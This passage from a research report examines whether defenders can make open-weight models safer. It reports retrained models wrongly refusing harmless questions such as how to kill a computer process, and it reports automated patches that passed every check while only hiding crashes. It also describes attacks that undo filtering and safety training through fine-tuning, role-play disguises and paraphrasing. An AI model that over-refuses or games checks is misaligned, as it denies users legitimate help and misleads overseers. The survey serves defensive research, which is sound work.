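The evidence on retraining is less favourable. Rathi and Radford counted how many tokens of medical text an attacker needed to retrain each model until it matched the unfiltered one. Token filtering raised the number to 13 times that for a standard unlearning method, but document filtering, the kind used in *Deep Ignorance*, raised it to only 1.5 times. O'Brien and colleagues had found that document filtering had a more than tenfold advantage over the defences they tested. Much of the gap may arise because the two studies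 measured different things. Rathi and Radford measured how well a model predicts medical text, and a model may learn the wording of a field long before it can answer an expert's questions.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used a similar measure and found filtering even easier to undo. An attacker needed only 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, to make a document-filtered model with a billion weights match an unfiltered one. They then added one training step after every 50 ordinary ones that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The attacker now needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many, and the model lost little general ability. That is still only 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining, and the attacker could eventually undo every defence they tested.

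Leaving data out failed most clearly in biology. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at AISI, trained protein models, which learn from protein sequences as a language model learns from text. Without viral proteins in its training data, the largest model, with 3 billion weights, was much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses but just as good on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing. The cost rose with the size of the model, so it might become an obstacle for much larger ones.

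This result shows what happens when data isn't scarce, since most of the relevant protein sequences are public. It therefore doesn't refute O'Brien and colleagues' argument about scarce data. Maiwald and colleagues concluded that society may also have to control access to the data or to the models. They saw some hope in controlling data, because their models did not readily learn about one family of viruses from data on the others.

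### Filtering by developers

Rathi and Radford write that most leading AI companies do some basic filtering for safety. Outsiders can't judge how well it works. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the companies that mentioned filtering gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the effect. EleutherAI names OpenAI's gpt-oss as one of the filtered models, but OpenAI's worst-case study showed that the model still had a good deal of knowledge about biological threats. A developer's statement that it filtered the data is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks dangerous knowledge.

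Filtering a vast collection of text is also hard to do completely, as Bengio and colleagues note, and it can conflict with a developer's commercial aims.

### Which dangers filtering suits

Filtering should work best for precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents and is hard to collect again. Some knowledge of biological and chemical weapons fits this description, but harmful tendencies don't. In other studies, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from one of these studies and found that filtering didn't consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning. They suspect that a model needs no special facts to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request. Fraud is similar, since a model that can write a polite letter from a bank can also write a fraudulent one.

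Programming skill is even harder to leave out, because it is also one of the main reasons people use these models. Bengio and colleagues cite programming as an example of the conflict between safety and usefulness. A developer could leave out texts on known attacks, but a model that is good at code can still find many flaws. A filter thorough enough to prevent that would also make the model bad at writing and repairing software, and defenders would lose a tool they need.

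Biology has a milder version of the same problem, since vaccine researchers need to know about viruses. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose storing each sensitive subject in a separate part of the model during pretraining. The developer could then publish the model without its virology part and give the complete version to trusted laboratories. In their tests, on models of up to 5 billion weights, deleting a part worked about as well as filtering the training data. However, they tried to retrain the missing knowledge with only about half a million tokens, and they expected an attacker with more data to recover some of it. The method also limits cyber misuse less than it seems to, because their cybersecurity part held knowledge from research papers on the subject, while most programming skill stayed in the core of the model.

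### What an outsider could do

With current methods, outsiders cannot remove dangerous knowledge from a released model by fine-tuning it. They would have to pretrain a new model on filtered data. For a model like those in *Deep Ignorance*, this takes about five days on 128 data-centre chips, and the contract for all of the project's pretraining was $476,000. A government or a group of universities could afford that. Matching a leading model would cost far more and require comparable data and training methods, which companies have commercial and legal reasons to keep secret.

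Pretraining a new model without the dangerous knowledge is a kind of counter-training in which a large lead in compute matters, because few misusers could pretrain such a model. But misusers would still have the unfiltered original, so the new model would mainly help honest users, if it is good enough to compete.

The original developer can do more than later defenders, with much less compute. Filtering the training data as O'Brien and colleagues did adds under 1% to the compute used for training, and the developer never has to release an unfiltered copy of the model. Even then, the protection lasts only until somebody publishes an equally capable model trained on unfiltered data.

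## Experiments: outsiders retraining a released model to be safer

Outsiders can train a released model to refuse harmful requests more often, but they can't fine-tune dangerous knowledge out of it. Many of the published attempts start from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. DeepSeek published the full model, which has 671 billion weights, and several smaller "distilled" models trained on R1's output.

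In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek rated its model's built-in safety as moderate, about level with an OpenAI model from May 2024. Adding a separate risk-control system made the model much safer, but anyone who downloads the weights has to set up their own.

### RealSafe-R1, step by step

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RealSafe-R1*, retrained five of the distilled models, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. The team came from Tsinghua University, the company RealAI and two other Chinese universities. They worked as follows:

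1. They took harmful requests from public collections. Some were plain, and others used disguises meant to trick a model into answering.
2. They gave the requests to the full-size R1, with an instruction to look for risks while reasoning and to refuse if a risk was obvious. R1's reasoning often mentioned a danger even when the model went on to comply, so the team expected that a clear instruction would be enough.
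3. They discarded every response that lacked an explicit refusal. This left 10,000 examples for plain requests and 5,000 for disguised ones.
4. They fine-tuned each distilled model on these examples in a single pass.
5. They compared the new models with the originals and published the new weights on Hugging Face.

Retraining cut the largest model's harmfulness score on plain requests from 0.25 to zero. When the requests were disguised, the score fell from 0.73 to 0.27 with one method and from 0.61 to 0.10 with another. Retraining helped less on harmful requests that real people had once put to ChatGPT. The model fully complied with 49.8% of these before retraining and 31.8% afterwards.

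The team reported no loss of general ability, and the largest model's average over five tests rose from 69.7% to 70.3%. But that average included a test of truthfulness, on which the model had improved a good deal. Its average on the other four tests, which covered mathematics, science and programming, fell by about one point. Programming scores fell at all five model sizes, by 0.6 to 3.6 points.

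The retrained models also refused many harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. The largest model fully answered 79.2% of such questions, down from 94.0%. The model with 7 billion weights fully answered only 9.6%, down from 90.0%, which is hard to reconcile with the team's description of a slight increase in refusals.

The likely cause is that all 15,000 examples ended in a refusal. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem when they retested RealSafe-R1. It wrongly refused 64.7% of harmless prompts, compared with 4.7% for the original model. Their own retrained model wrongly refused 47.7%. Adding harmless questions with helpful answers to that model's training cut the figure to 22.3%, while the share of harmful prompts it handled safely fell only from 99.0% to 96.1%.

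### Retraining the full-size R1

In September 2025, Huawei and Zhejiang University published DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a retrained version of the full 671-billion-weight DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek does not appear to have taken part, according to *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Content Rules* (Jackson, 2025). The project's own page, *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架*, lists four stages: writing safe examples in Chinese and English, fine-tuning on them, further training that rewards safe behaviour, and testing.

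Huawei retrained DeepSeek's R1 model using 1,000 of its Ascend AI chips, according to The Standard's *Chinas Huawei co develops DeepSeek model improves censoring*. The company said the new model blocked nearly 100% of common harmful requests but only 40% of those disguised with role-play or codes. Its overall score was 83%, which Huawei put at 8% to 15% above several models, including the original R1. Performance fell by less than 1%.

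Huawei counted politically sensitive content among the harms a safe model should block. Chinese regulators require public AI models to reflect the country's "socialist values", so a Chinese company may need that feature, but a journalist might regard it as damage. Whoever retrains a model decides what it should refuse, and other defenders may not want the result.

Sun and colleagues also retrained the full R1, using 15,000 examples and 1,024 Ascend chips. Safe answers on their main test rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, and general-knowledge accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. The safety score for the model's written reasoning rose more, from 38% to 73%. This reasoning can reveal harmful details even when the final answer is a refusal.

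Few outsiders have a thousand AI chips, but retraining takes that many only because the full R1 is so large. *R1-ACT* (2025) describes retraining a model with 8 billion weights on a single graphics card in 90 minutes, using 1,000 examples. Compute is therefore not much of a limit on safety retraining for small models, and a defender with a hundred times as much would gain little from it. Speed may matter more, since Sun and colleagues published their work in November 2026, almost two years after R1's release and in the same month that Moonshot released the weights of the far more capable Kimi K3.1 Pro.

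### The cost in ability

Some safety retraining has damaged a model's abilities much more than these projects did. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight reasoning model on 1,000 harmful questions, each paired with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal. Training took about ten minutes on eight data-centre chips. The model almost stopped giving harmful answers, but it lost about half of its accuracy on mathematics and science. Training on examples with longer reasoning reduced accuracy less but removed fewer harmful answers.

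Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that the damage came from the style of the examples. A model that learns to refuse from text by another model or a person also learns to reason in an unfamiliar way. They therefore asked the model they wanted to retrain, which had 7 billion weights, to put the examples into its own words first. Both teams measured harmful answers with questions from the same collection:

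| Model and training | Harmful answers | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues' model, before safety retraining | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| After short refusals | 0.8% | 32.5% |
| After refusals with longer reasoning | 30.8% | 56.3% |
| Xie and colleagues' model, before safety retraining | 55.1% | 57.8% |
| After short refusals | 1.2% | 18.5% |
| After the same refusals in the model's own words | 1.9% | 48.7% |

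Rewording the examples preserved most of the model's reasoning ability and made it only slightly less safe overall, although the share of disguised requests it handled safely fell from 98.8% to 91.2%. Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals. They took this as a sign that safety training mostly activates knowledge the model already has.

The importance of style may explain why RealSafe-R1 lost so little ability, since its examples came from R1, the model that the distilled versions had learned from. But in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues found that simply training models to copy R1's safe answers did not make them much safer, and traced the failure to five risky patterns in the responses. The RealSafe-R1 team had explicitly told R1 to refuse, which may explain the different result.

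Sun and colleagues tried to protect ability by changing the training itself. Let g_s be the gradient of the safety loss and g_r the gradient of the reasoning loss, which is high when the model does badly at tasks such as mathematics. Their dot product, g_s · g_r, is negative when a step towards safety would make the model worse at reasoning. The method replaces g_s with a corrected gradient:

g_new = g_s − [min(0, g_s · g_r) / |g_r|²] g_r

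If the dot product is positive, the formula leaves g_s unchanged. If it is negative, the formula removes the part of the step that works against reasoning. Suppose a model has only two weights, g_s is (3, −1) and g_r is (0, 2). The dot product is −2 and |g_r|² is 4, so the corrected gradient is (3, 0), which no longer conflicts with g_r.

Sun and colleagues say this effectively eliminates the loss of reasoning ability, but the guarantee is only approximate for training steps of a realistic size. Their 7-billion-weight model's average on general tests fell from 65.5% to 64.8%, and its score on one programming test fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, compared with 32.5% without the correction. For the full R1, the only measure of ability they compared with the original's was the general-knowledge test.

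Other retraining methods can also make larger open models give far fewer harmful answers while keeping most of their ability. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) reports that retraining cut a 70-billion-weight DeepSeek model's rate of harmful answers on one test from 21.8% to 0.5%, while its accuracy on hard science questions fell only from 59.1% to 58.1%.

### Repairing a damaged copy

Repair after harmful fine-tuning starts from a model whose safeguards someone has already weakened, on purpose or by accident. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on a single well-chosen example was enough to repair such a model. The example paired a question about bypassing security checks with a two-sentence refusal.

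A Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights complied with 1.5% of harmful requests as released, 95.5% after harmful fine-tuning, and 0% after the repair. A Mistral model went from 23.6% to 98.5% and then to 16.4%, so the repair made it slightly safer than when it was released. Repairing an older Llama model took between one and two minutes of computing.

The team argued that one example can have such a large effect because safety training and harmful training push the weights in nearly opposite directions, and only a few directions matter. The repair also worked after harmless fine-tuning. Training Llama 3 to summarise conversations raised its compliance with harmful requests to 30.9%. The repair reduced this to zero and left the model just as good at summarising.

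Other repairs need no further training of the damaged model. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) directly edited the weights of public medical, legal and financial models that had become less safe through specialised training. The edits strengthened a pattern of activations associated with refusal in the original model. In an early test on a medical model, one version of the edit cut the success rate of an automated method of tricking the model from 31% to 4%, but compliance with harmful requests on another measure rose from 1.4% to 2.8%.

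*HyperSafe* (2026) describes an add-on that runs beside a fine-tuned model so that harmful prompts get a refusal. It cut the rate of harmful answers from 19–31% to below 1%, and on average task accuracy stayed within 1% of its previous level.

All of these repairs need the cooperation of whoever runs the damaged copy. Zhang, He and colleagues considered a company that fine-tunes a model on a customer's data and runs it on its own servers. If the customer slips in harmful examples, the company can repair the model before anyone uses it. Nobody has this kind of central control over an open-weight model, as Hossain and colleagues point out, so a fraudster who has damaged his own copy would have to apply the repair himself.

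Even when a company controls the model, a customer may prepare for a safety repair. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports a repair that restored refusals on four models after short fine-tuning. On one of them, ordinary changes in training weakened the repair, and a deliberate attacker defeated it. A related safeguard keeps part of the model fixed during fine-tuning, and it could still help when a few harmful examples get into the data by accident.

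### Whom the safer copy protects

RealSafe illustrates its 7-billion-weight model with a request for an e-mail that tricks people into revealing their bank details. The original model starts drafting the e-mail, and the retrained one refuses. A bank that uses the retrained model in its customer service therefore avoids helping a customer with this fraud. But the customer can download the original model from the same site and make the same request.

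Safety retraining mainly protects businesses that don't want their product to give harmful answers, and users who might otherwise receive them. It also helps a parent who installs the safer copy on a family computer, as long as the children don't install another model. Repair also protects a clinic that has made its model less safe by training it on appointment records, and the patients who use it. For these people, the experiments pass the test for counter-training, because the same model gave fewer harmful answers after someone changed its weights. A business could also get some of this protection by putting a filter in front of the original model.

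The protection can be written as a simple product. Let a be the share of harmful requests that people put to the safer copy instead of the original, and r the fraction of harmful answers that retraining prevents on those requests:

share of harmful answers prevented = a × r

Suppose, with invented figures, that half of the harmful requests businesses receive go to a safer copy (a = 0.5), and that retraining prevents 90% of the harmful answers there (r = 0.9). The businesses then give 45% fewer harmful answers. For fraudsters who keep the original, a is zero, so even very good retraining prevents none of the harmful answers they get. More compute can raise r, but it doesn't directly raise a.

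### How many people download it

The little evidence on adoption suggests that a is small. RealSafe's 7-billion-weight model had 349 downloads in a month in the summer of 2026. The original had about 304,400 in 30 days that summer, according to DEV.co's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B*, which repeats Hugging Face's count. That is roughly 870 times as many. Counting other versions of the original widens the gap. LM Studio's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B-GGUF*, a compressed copy for personal computers, had 547,082 downloads in a month in early 2025.

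Downloads are a rough measure of use, because one person's software may fetch the same model many times, while a company may download it once and serve a million customers. The figures for the two models also come from different months. This is a single comparison, and the safer model in it refuses most harmless questions that sound dangerous. A better safe copy might be downloaded more. Even so, a gap of several hundred to one is too large for timing alone to explain.

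A safer copy could reach many users even if only a few large organisations adopt it. DeepSeek-R1-Safe needs at least eight servers to run, so a typical adopter would be a company or public body that offers it to many people. China's content rules give such organisations a reason to choose it.

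## Experiments: training a model to detect or oppose misuse

A fraudster can ignore a safer copy of a model, but he can't ignore a defensive model that checks his messages before they reach the victim. Some of the earliest defensive models were detectors that distinguish machine-written text from human writing. Their builders disagreed about whether a defender needs the released model to build a detector.

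In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but held back the larger versions because it feared fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. Jeremy Howard responded within days in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). He estimated that reproducing the model would cost around $100,000, and thought the most likely misuser was a foreign power that could easily pay. He saw only one practical defence, which was to use the same tools to identify disinformation and push back against it. He was still undecided about release, because it would bring the misuse sooner, but withholding the model would leave people with fewer defences.

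### Grover as its own detector

In May 2019, *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues) provided the first substantial evidence for Howard's idea. The paper introduced Grover, a model designed to generate fake news articles to fit a given headline, source and date. When Grover rewrote articles from propaganda sites, readers rated the new versions 2.42 out of 3 for trustworthiness, compared with 2.19 for the human-written originals.

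To make a detector, the team took a copy of Grover saved shortly before the end of its training, added a final layer that labels an article as human or machine, and fine-tuned it on 5,000 articles of each kind. They did much the same with other language models, then tested all of them on 8,000 new articles, where guessing would be right half the time. The results for the larger detectors were:

| Detector | Weights | Accuracy on articles by the largest Grover (1.5 billion weights) | Accuracy on articles by the middle Grover (355 million) |
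|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | 1.5 billion | 91.6% | 98.7% |
| Grover | 355 million | 79.5% | 91.0% |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1% | 77.2% |
| BERT | 340 million | 68.0% | 78.9% |

Zellers and colleagues concluded that the best defence against Grover was Grover itself, but their top detector was more than four times as large as any rival. Among detectors of about the same size, Grover beat the next best by 9 to 12 percentage points. Some of that lead may have come from Grover's training on 120 gigabytes of news, although the team had also given BERT extra training on news. Starting from the generator probably helped, but by much less than the gap between 70% and 92%.

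Size made at least as much difference. Grover detectors scored above 98% when larger than the generator and below 81% when smaller. This is good evidence for the argument from compute, since a defender who can afford a bigger model than the misuser's can catch nearly all of that model's output. But if the misuser runs the largest published model, the defender has to train a bigger one from scratch. Training the largest Grover cost about $25,000, which many misusers could also have paid.

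Zellers and colleagues suspected that Grover did well because it ranks possible words in the same order as the generator. A language model that picks freely among all possible words sometimes picks a strange one, and its text drifts away from normal prose. People who run such models therefore often restrict the choice to the likeliest words, which together have a probability of p. Human writers don't follow this rule. The chance that every word of a human text happens to fall within the permitted set is roughly:

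pⁿ

Here n is the number of words. If p is 0.96, the chance that a 100-word human text stays within the set is 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 1.7%, whereas a machine's text always does. A detector can detect that the unlikely words are missing, provided the same words count as unlikely for both it and the generator.

A defender may have very few examples of a misuser's text. Zellers and colleagues found that a detector trained on no more than 256 articles from the largest Grover model did no better than guessing. Adding articles from the middle-sized Grover raised its accuracy to around 78%. Anyone who can download the misuser's model can generate as many examples as they like, and in further experiments more examples raised accuracy to as much as 98%. Zellers and colleagues argued that keeping generators private would leave people with little recourse against attacks, and they released Grover to other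 researchers.

### OpenAI's detector for GPT-2

OpenAI's own results later that year weakened the case for releasing generators. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, which learns by filling gaps in text and isn't designed to write. It detected text from the largest GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy. It also consistently beat a fine-tuned GPT-2 of the same size, perhaps because a model that only classifies text can process it in both directions. Even the larger RoBERTa model had less than a quarter as many weights as the largest GPT-2, so the defender needed neither the generator nor a bigger model.

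RoBERTa needed examples of GPT-2's writing to learn to detect it. OpenAI published samples from all four sizes of GPT-2 in May 2019, about six months before it released the largest model. A developer can therefore give defenders the samples they need to train a detector without giving anyone the weights.

The 95% figure applied to fairly long texts. Accuracy fell below roughly 90% for texts under about 70 words, so the detector would have been less reliable on many social media posts. Accuracy also depended on how the user had set GPT-2 to choose its words. Detectors trained on output from a large version of GPT-2 worked well on text from smaller versions, but those trained on a small version's output did worse on text from larger ones. A defender who trains a detector only on the output of today's open models may therefore miss text from the next generation.

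Public weights also let a misuser change how the model writes. OpenAI tested a simple detector that used GPT-2's own word probabilities without any further training. Its accuracy was 83% to 85%, but fell to 76% when the researchers fine-tuned the generator on Amazon reviews. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing, and Grover failed to detect most of the output. OpenAI found that training a detector on more varied samples helped it detect text from fine-tuned generators. Defenders can respond this way, but each new fine-tuned generator can still evade detection at first.

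### Paraphrased text and unfamiliar models

A misuser can also run his text through a second model that rewords it. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) tested detectors on human paragraphs that a language model had reworded. When the detector had not seen the paraphrasing model, its average F1 score was about 73%. F1 combines the share of machine texts a detector catches with the share of texts it flags that are machine-written. The best all-round detector, again a fine-tuned RoBERTa, reached 78%. These models date from around the same time as GPT-2, so the scores are a poor guide to current detectors.

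In *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods*, Shportko and Verbitsky (2026) compared a fine-tuned RoBERTa, Binoculars, text feature analysis, and combinations of these detectors. The combinations that included Binoculars did best on ordinary text, but their performance also fell the most when the text was paraphrased. A platform that chose its detector by accuracy on unaltered text could therefore pick one that does much worse on paraphrased text.

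Other tests found much smaller losses. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) used text from three open-weight models. Paraphrasing lowered the score of Fast-DetectGPT, a widely used detector, by between 1.5 and 2.7 points out of 100, and that of the paper's own method by less than one point. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), Fast-DetectGPT did slightly better on paraphrased machine text than on the original, with an AUROC of 0.96 compared with 0.95. AUROC is the chance that the detector rates a random machine text as more likely to be machine-written than a random human one. The paper attributes the improvement to the paraphraser, which is itself a language model and so can make a text look more machine-written by rewording it.

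The same paper tried using extra compute for defence. Instead of scoring a document directly, the researchers had a model paraphrase it five times and scored the paraphrases, hoping to undo any tricks in the original wording. This lowered the AUROC from 0.95 to 0.81 on untouched text and from 0.96 to 0.77 on text that an attacker had already paraphrased, because the paraphrasing overwrote the traces of authorship that the detector relies on.

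### How often an alarm is right

Most of these tests used similar numbers of human and machine texts, but few real settings are like that. Suppose a detector catches 95% of machine-written items and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, and that one item in 1,000 comes from a machine. In a batch of 100,000 items, the detector catches 95 of the 100 machine-written ones. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 written by people. It has raised 1,094 alarms, and about 9% of them are right. The general formula is:

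share of alarms that are right = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Here b is the share of items written by a machine, s is the share of those the detector catches, and f is the share of human items it wrongly flags. Catching every machine-written item would leave the figure at about 9%, while cutting wrong flags from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. A defender with spare compute should therefore use it mainly to reduce false alarms. AUROC alone isn't enough to judge progress, because it doesn't measure the false-alarm rate at the chosen threshold.

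A platform can also combine evidence from many posts. The Middlebury researchers found that Grover missed most of the fine-tuned output but almost never flagged human writing, so even one or two flags per hundred posts would justify suspicion of an account. Suppose, with invented figures, that a detector catches 2% of machine text and wrongly flags one human text in 10,000, and that the platform investigates any account with at least two flags among 200 posts. If flags occur independently, it will investigate 91% of machine-run accounts and 0.02% of human ones. If one account in 1,000 is machine-run, about 82% of the investigations will be justified.

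In practice, flags aren't fully independent, because a person who writes like a machine may be flagged repeatedly. The method also requires the account's whole history, which is available to a platform but not to a newspaper reader. Solaiman and colleagues expected platforms to rely increasingly on this kind of information, such as who posts from which internet address and how quickly. They thought detectors based on the text alone would no longer be enough if models learned to imitate human writing perfectly.

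Even when a detector correctly flags a text as machine-written, that doesn't prove anyone is misusing a model. Zellers and colleagues noted that machines also write true news, and many honest people now use a model to draft their letters. An e-mail provider that wants to stop fraud needs a filter that recognises fraud, whether a person or a model wrote it.

### Guard models

Guard models classify requests and other text by their content. A company that offers a chatbot can use a guard to screen each request and block harmful ones before they reach the chatbot. The guard can also check the chatbot's answer before the customer sees it. Unlike safety retraining, this doesn't change the chatbot's weights or abilities.

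Many guards are fine-tuned open-weight models. *TRACE* (2026) benchmarks 18 guards, including one that Nvidia built from Llama 3.1 and one that the Allen Institute for AI built from a Mistral model. Open weights help because a guard's maker doesn't have to pay for pretraining. But a guard doesn't have to be built from the same model as the chatbot it monitors. A company can put a guard based on Qwen in front of a Llama chatbot or a closed-weight one.

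OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, in versions with 20 and 120 billion weights. *AprielGuard* (2025), which introduces a competing guard, describes them as versions of gpt-oss fine-tuned to apply a written policy that the user supplies. A bank could write a rule against messages that ask for passwords, and later reword it without retraining the model. Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard, released in 2026, is a guard built on the company's open Qwen3 models. According to *TRACE*, it judges both requests and answers, using either built-in risk categories or the operator's own, and explains its decisions.

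A guard model is evidence for counter-training only if its special training makes it perform better. *SafePro* (2026) tested the smaller version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard on instructions for professional work, some of them unsafe. Gpt-oss-safeguard did much better than Qwen3Guard, but large general-purpose models prompted to act as judges did much better than either. The paper concludes that the guards lacked specialist knowledge. This is a poor result for counter-training, although the general-purpose models used more computing power, since guards are kept small so that a company can afford to run one on every message. A fairer test of the training would compare gpt-oss-safeguard with ordinary gpt-oss, giving both the same written policy.

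A more capable guard model can also be stricter. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) compared general-purpose models as guards for an AI research assistant. GPT-5 stopped 62.5% of harmful cases and refused 5.9% of harmless ones, while the older GPT-4o stopped 53.6% and refused 3.7%. If 100 of every 10,000 requests were harmful, switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 would stop about nine more of them and refuse about 215 more harmless ones. Whether the switch is worthwhile depends on how much harm those nine requests would have caused.

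The operator makes that decision. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a guard whose sensitivity administrators set to high, medium or low, depending on how much risk they will accept. A hospital can therefore use a guard to stop its chatbot from explaining how to poison someone, but a poisoner who runs a copy of the same model on his own laptop is the operator and can leave the guard off.

### Models trained to find software flaws

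Repairing software avoids this difficulty, since a fixed flaw is no use to an attacker, whatever model they run. Some researchers have trained models specifically to find flaws. *VulnLLM-R* (2025) argues for this approach on the grounds that general-purpose models may not know enough about security, and that a model that doesn't reason through the code may learn only superficial patterns. It also acknowledges that training a reasoning model by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers, takes a lot of computing power.

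Tests of open-weight models provide only weak support for specialisation. *Revisiting Vul-RAG* (2026) tested whether several of them could distinguish flawed code from a repaired version. A general Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored only one percentage point lower than a model specialised in code. Reasoning models did best and wrote much longer answers, so using more compute to answer may have helped. But the best of them judged both versions correctly in only 29% of pairs.

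False alarms are a problem here too. *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) tested 22 open and closed models. CodeGemma, an open model with 7 billion weights that Google specialised for code, caught 86% of the flaws in a standard test, but 43% of its alarms were false. That proportion would be higher in ordinary software, where flawed passages are much rarer than in a test set. Volunteer maintainers could spend all the time they have for a project dismissing false alarms.

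### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest test of automated repair so far is the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that the US military's research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. Seven of the original 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. Their systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on widely used open-source programs in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

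Together, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier, they found 37% and patched 25%. The systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. They also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18, but a later analysis by Cen Zhang, Younggi Park and colleagues (2026), *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, counted 25, of which the teams had patched 12.

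DARPA put the average cost at $152 per task, but tasks included more than fixing flaws. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* explains that a successful task could be a patch, a proof that a flaw exists, a verdict on a security alert, or a report linking such findings. The teams spent a total of $359,000, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them fixed. A single system working alone might spend less per fix, since the seven teams often duplicated one another's work.

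Cen Zhang and colleagues published what each team spent, which allows a rough check on whether more compute led to better results:

| Team | Total spending | Spending on language models | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | $103,300 | $29,400 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | $39,600 | $21,100 | 219.4 |
| Theori | $31,800 | $11,500 | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | $75,400 | $12,200 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | $57,800 | $2,900 | 135.9 |
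| 42-b3yond-6ug | $39,800 | $1,100 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | $7,800 | $600 | 9.6 |

The team that spent the most won, and teams that spent more on language models mostly scored higher. But Fuzzing Brain spent more than twice as much as Theori in total and scored lower. No team used up either of its allowances, so the budget didn't limit their scores. Cen Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to reliability. Three systems had severe breakdowns, two of them probably because one program, Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space. A system that keeps running also keeps spending, so reliability may explain some of the link between spending and score.

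Standard tools did surprisingly well. Cen Zhang and colleagues ran a conventional bug-finding technique that feeds programs varied inputs, and it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, correctly patched 33 when given proof of each flaw. The researchers concluded that a system which applied such tools reliably would have finished in the top three. The finalists' systems still found and fixed many flaws that these tools could not, mostly through better use of general language models.

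Experts who read the Claude Code patches that had passed every automatic check found that 38% were wrong. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause, for instance by cutting off an endless loop after a fixed number of iterations. Others changed what the program did. Among the two highest-scoring teams, 16% to 21% of patches were wrong. More compute can produce more patches, but someone who understands the program still has to read them.

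Open-weight models played only a small part in the competition. About 94% of the spending on language models went to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the rest to Google and xAI. Two teams fine-tuned open models, but only Team Atlanta used its model in the final. Cen Zhang and colleagues explain that fine-tuning was costly and uncertain, and that good training data was hard to get, while prompting a leading commercial model was more predictable. The competition's rules also favoured commercial models, because the companies donated credits for them.

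Team Atlanta's model is nonetheless a real case of defenders retraining a released model. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the team's account of its system, starts from an experiment with a flaw in the web server Nginx. A commercial model that tried to patch it without seeing the definitions of two data structures produced code that compiled in only 5 of 20 attempts. With the definitions, 18 of 20 compiled. Large programs contain far too much code to send to a model in full, so the team trained a small one to choose the relevant parts:

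1. The small model, a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights, reads a crash report and names the pieces of code it wants to see.
2. The system fetches them, and the model can ask for more, up to four times in training.
3. A large commercial model reads the selected code and writes a patch.
4. The system checks whether the patched program compiles, still works and no longer has the flaw, and rewards the small model accordingly.

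The team trained the model on only seven flaws, using eight data-centre chips. Later versions led to fewer badly broken patches, so the fine-tuning seems to have helped, though the original Llama was already fairly good at choosing code. Training on new flaws also made the model forget some of what it had learned from earlier ones. In the winning system, the retrained open model only chose the relevant code, and a closed model wrote the repair. The team compared versions of its small model only with one another, so its results don't show how much better the system was than one in which a commercial model chose the code.

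DARPA required the finalists to publish their systems. The code that organises the work is open, but much of the reasoning came from closed models that the teams paid for per use. A defender who downloads one of these systems, which reports often call open-source AI, still has to supply a language model.

The systems have since found real flaws at modest cost. According to Cybersecurity Dive, by March 2026 the teams had reported 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite, and had earned $830,000 in additional prizes. Companies that run critical infrastructure have been slower to use the systems. Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five such organisations. Its researcher Tyler Nighswander said some thought their own security staff were enough, while others were interested but couldn't get permission, which he called the biggest limitation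 so far.

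## Modified open models in circulation, and how officials judge the risk

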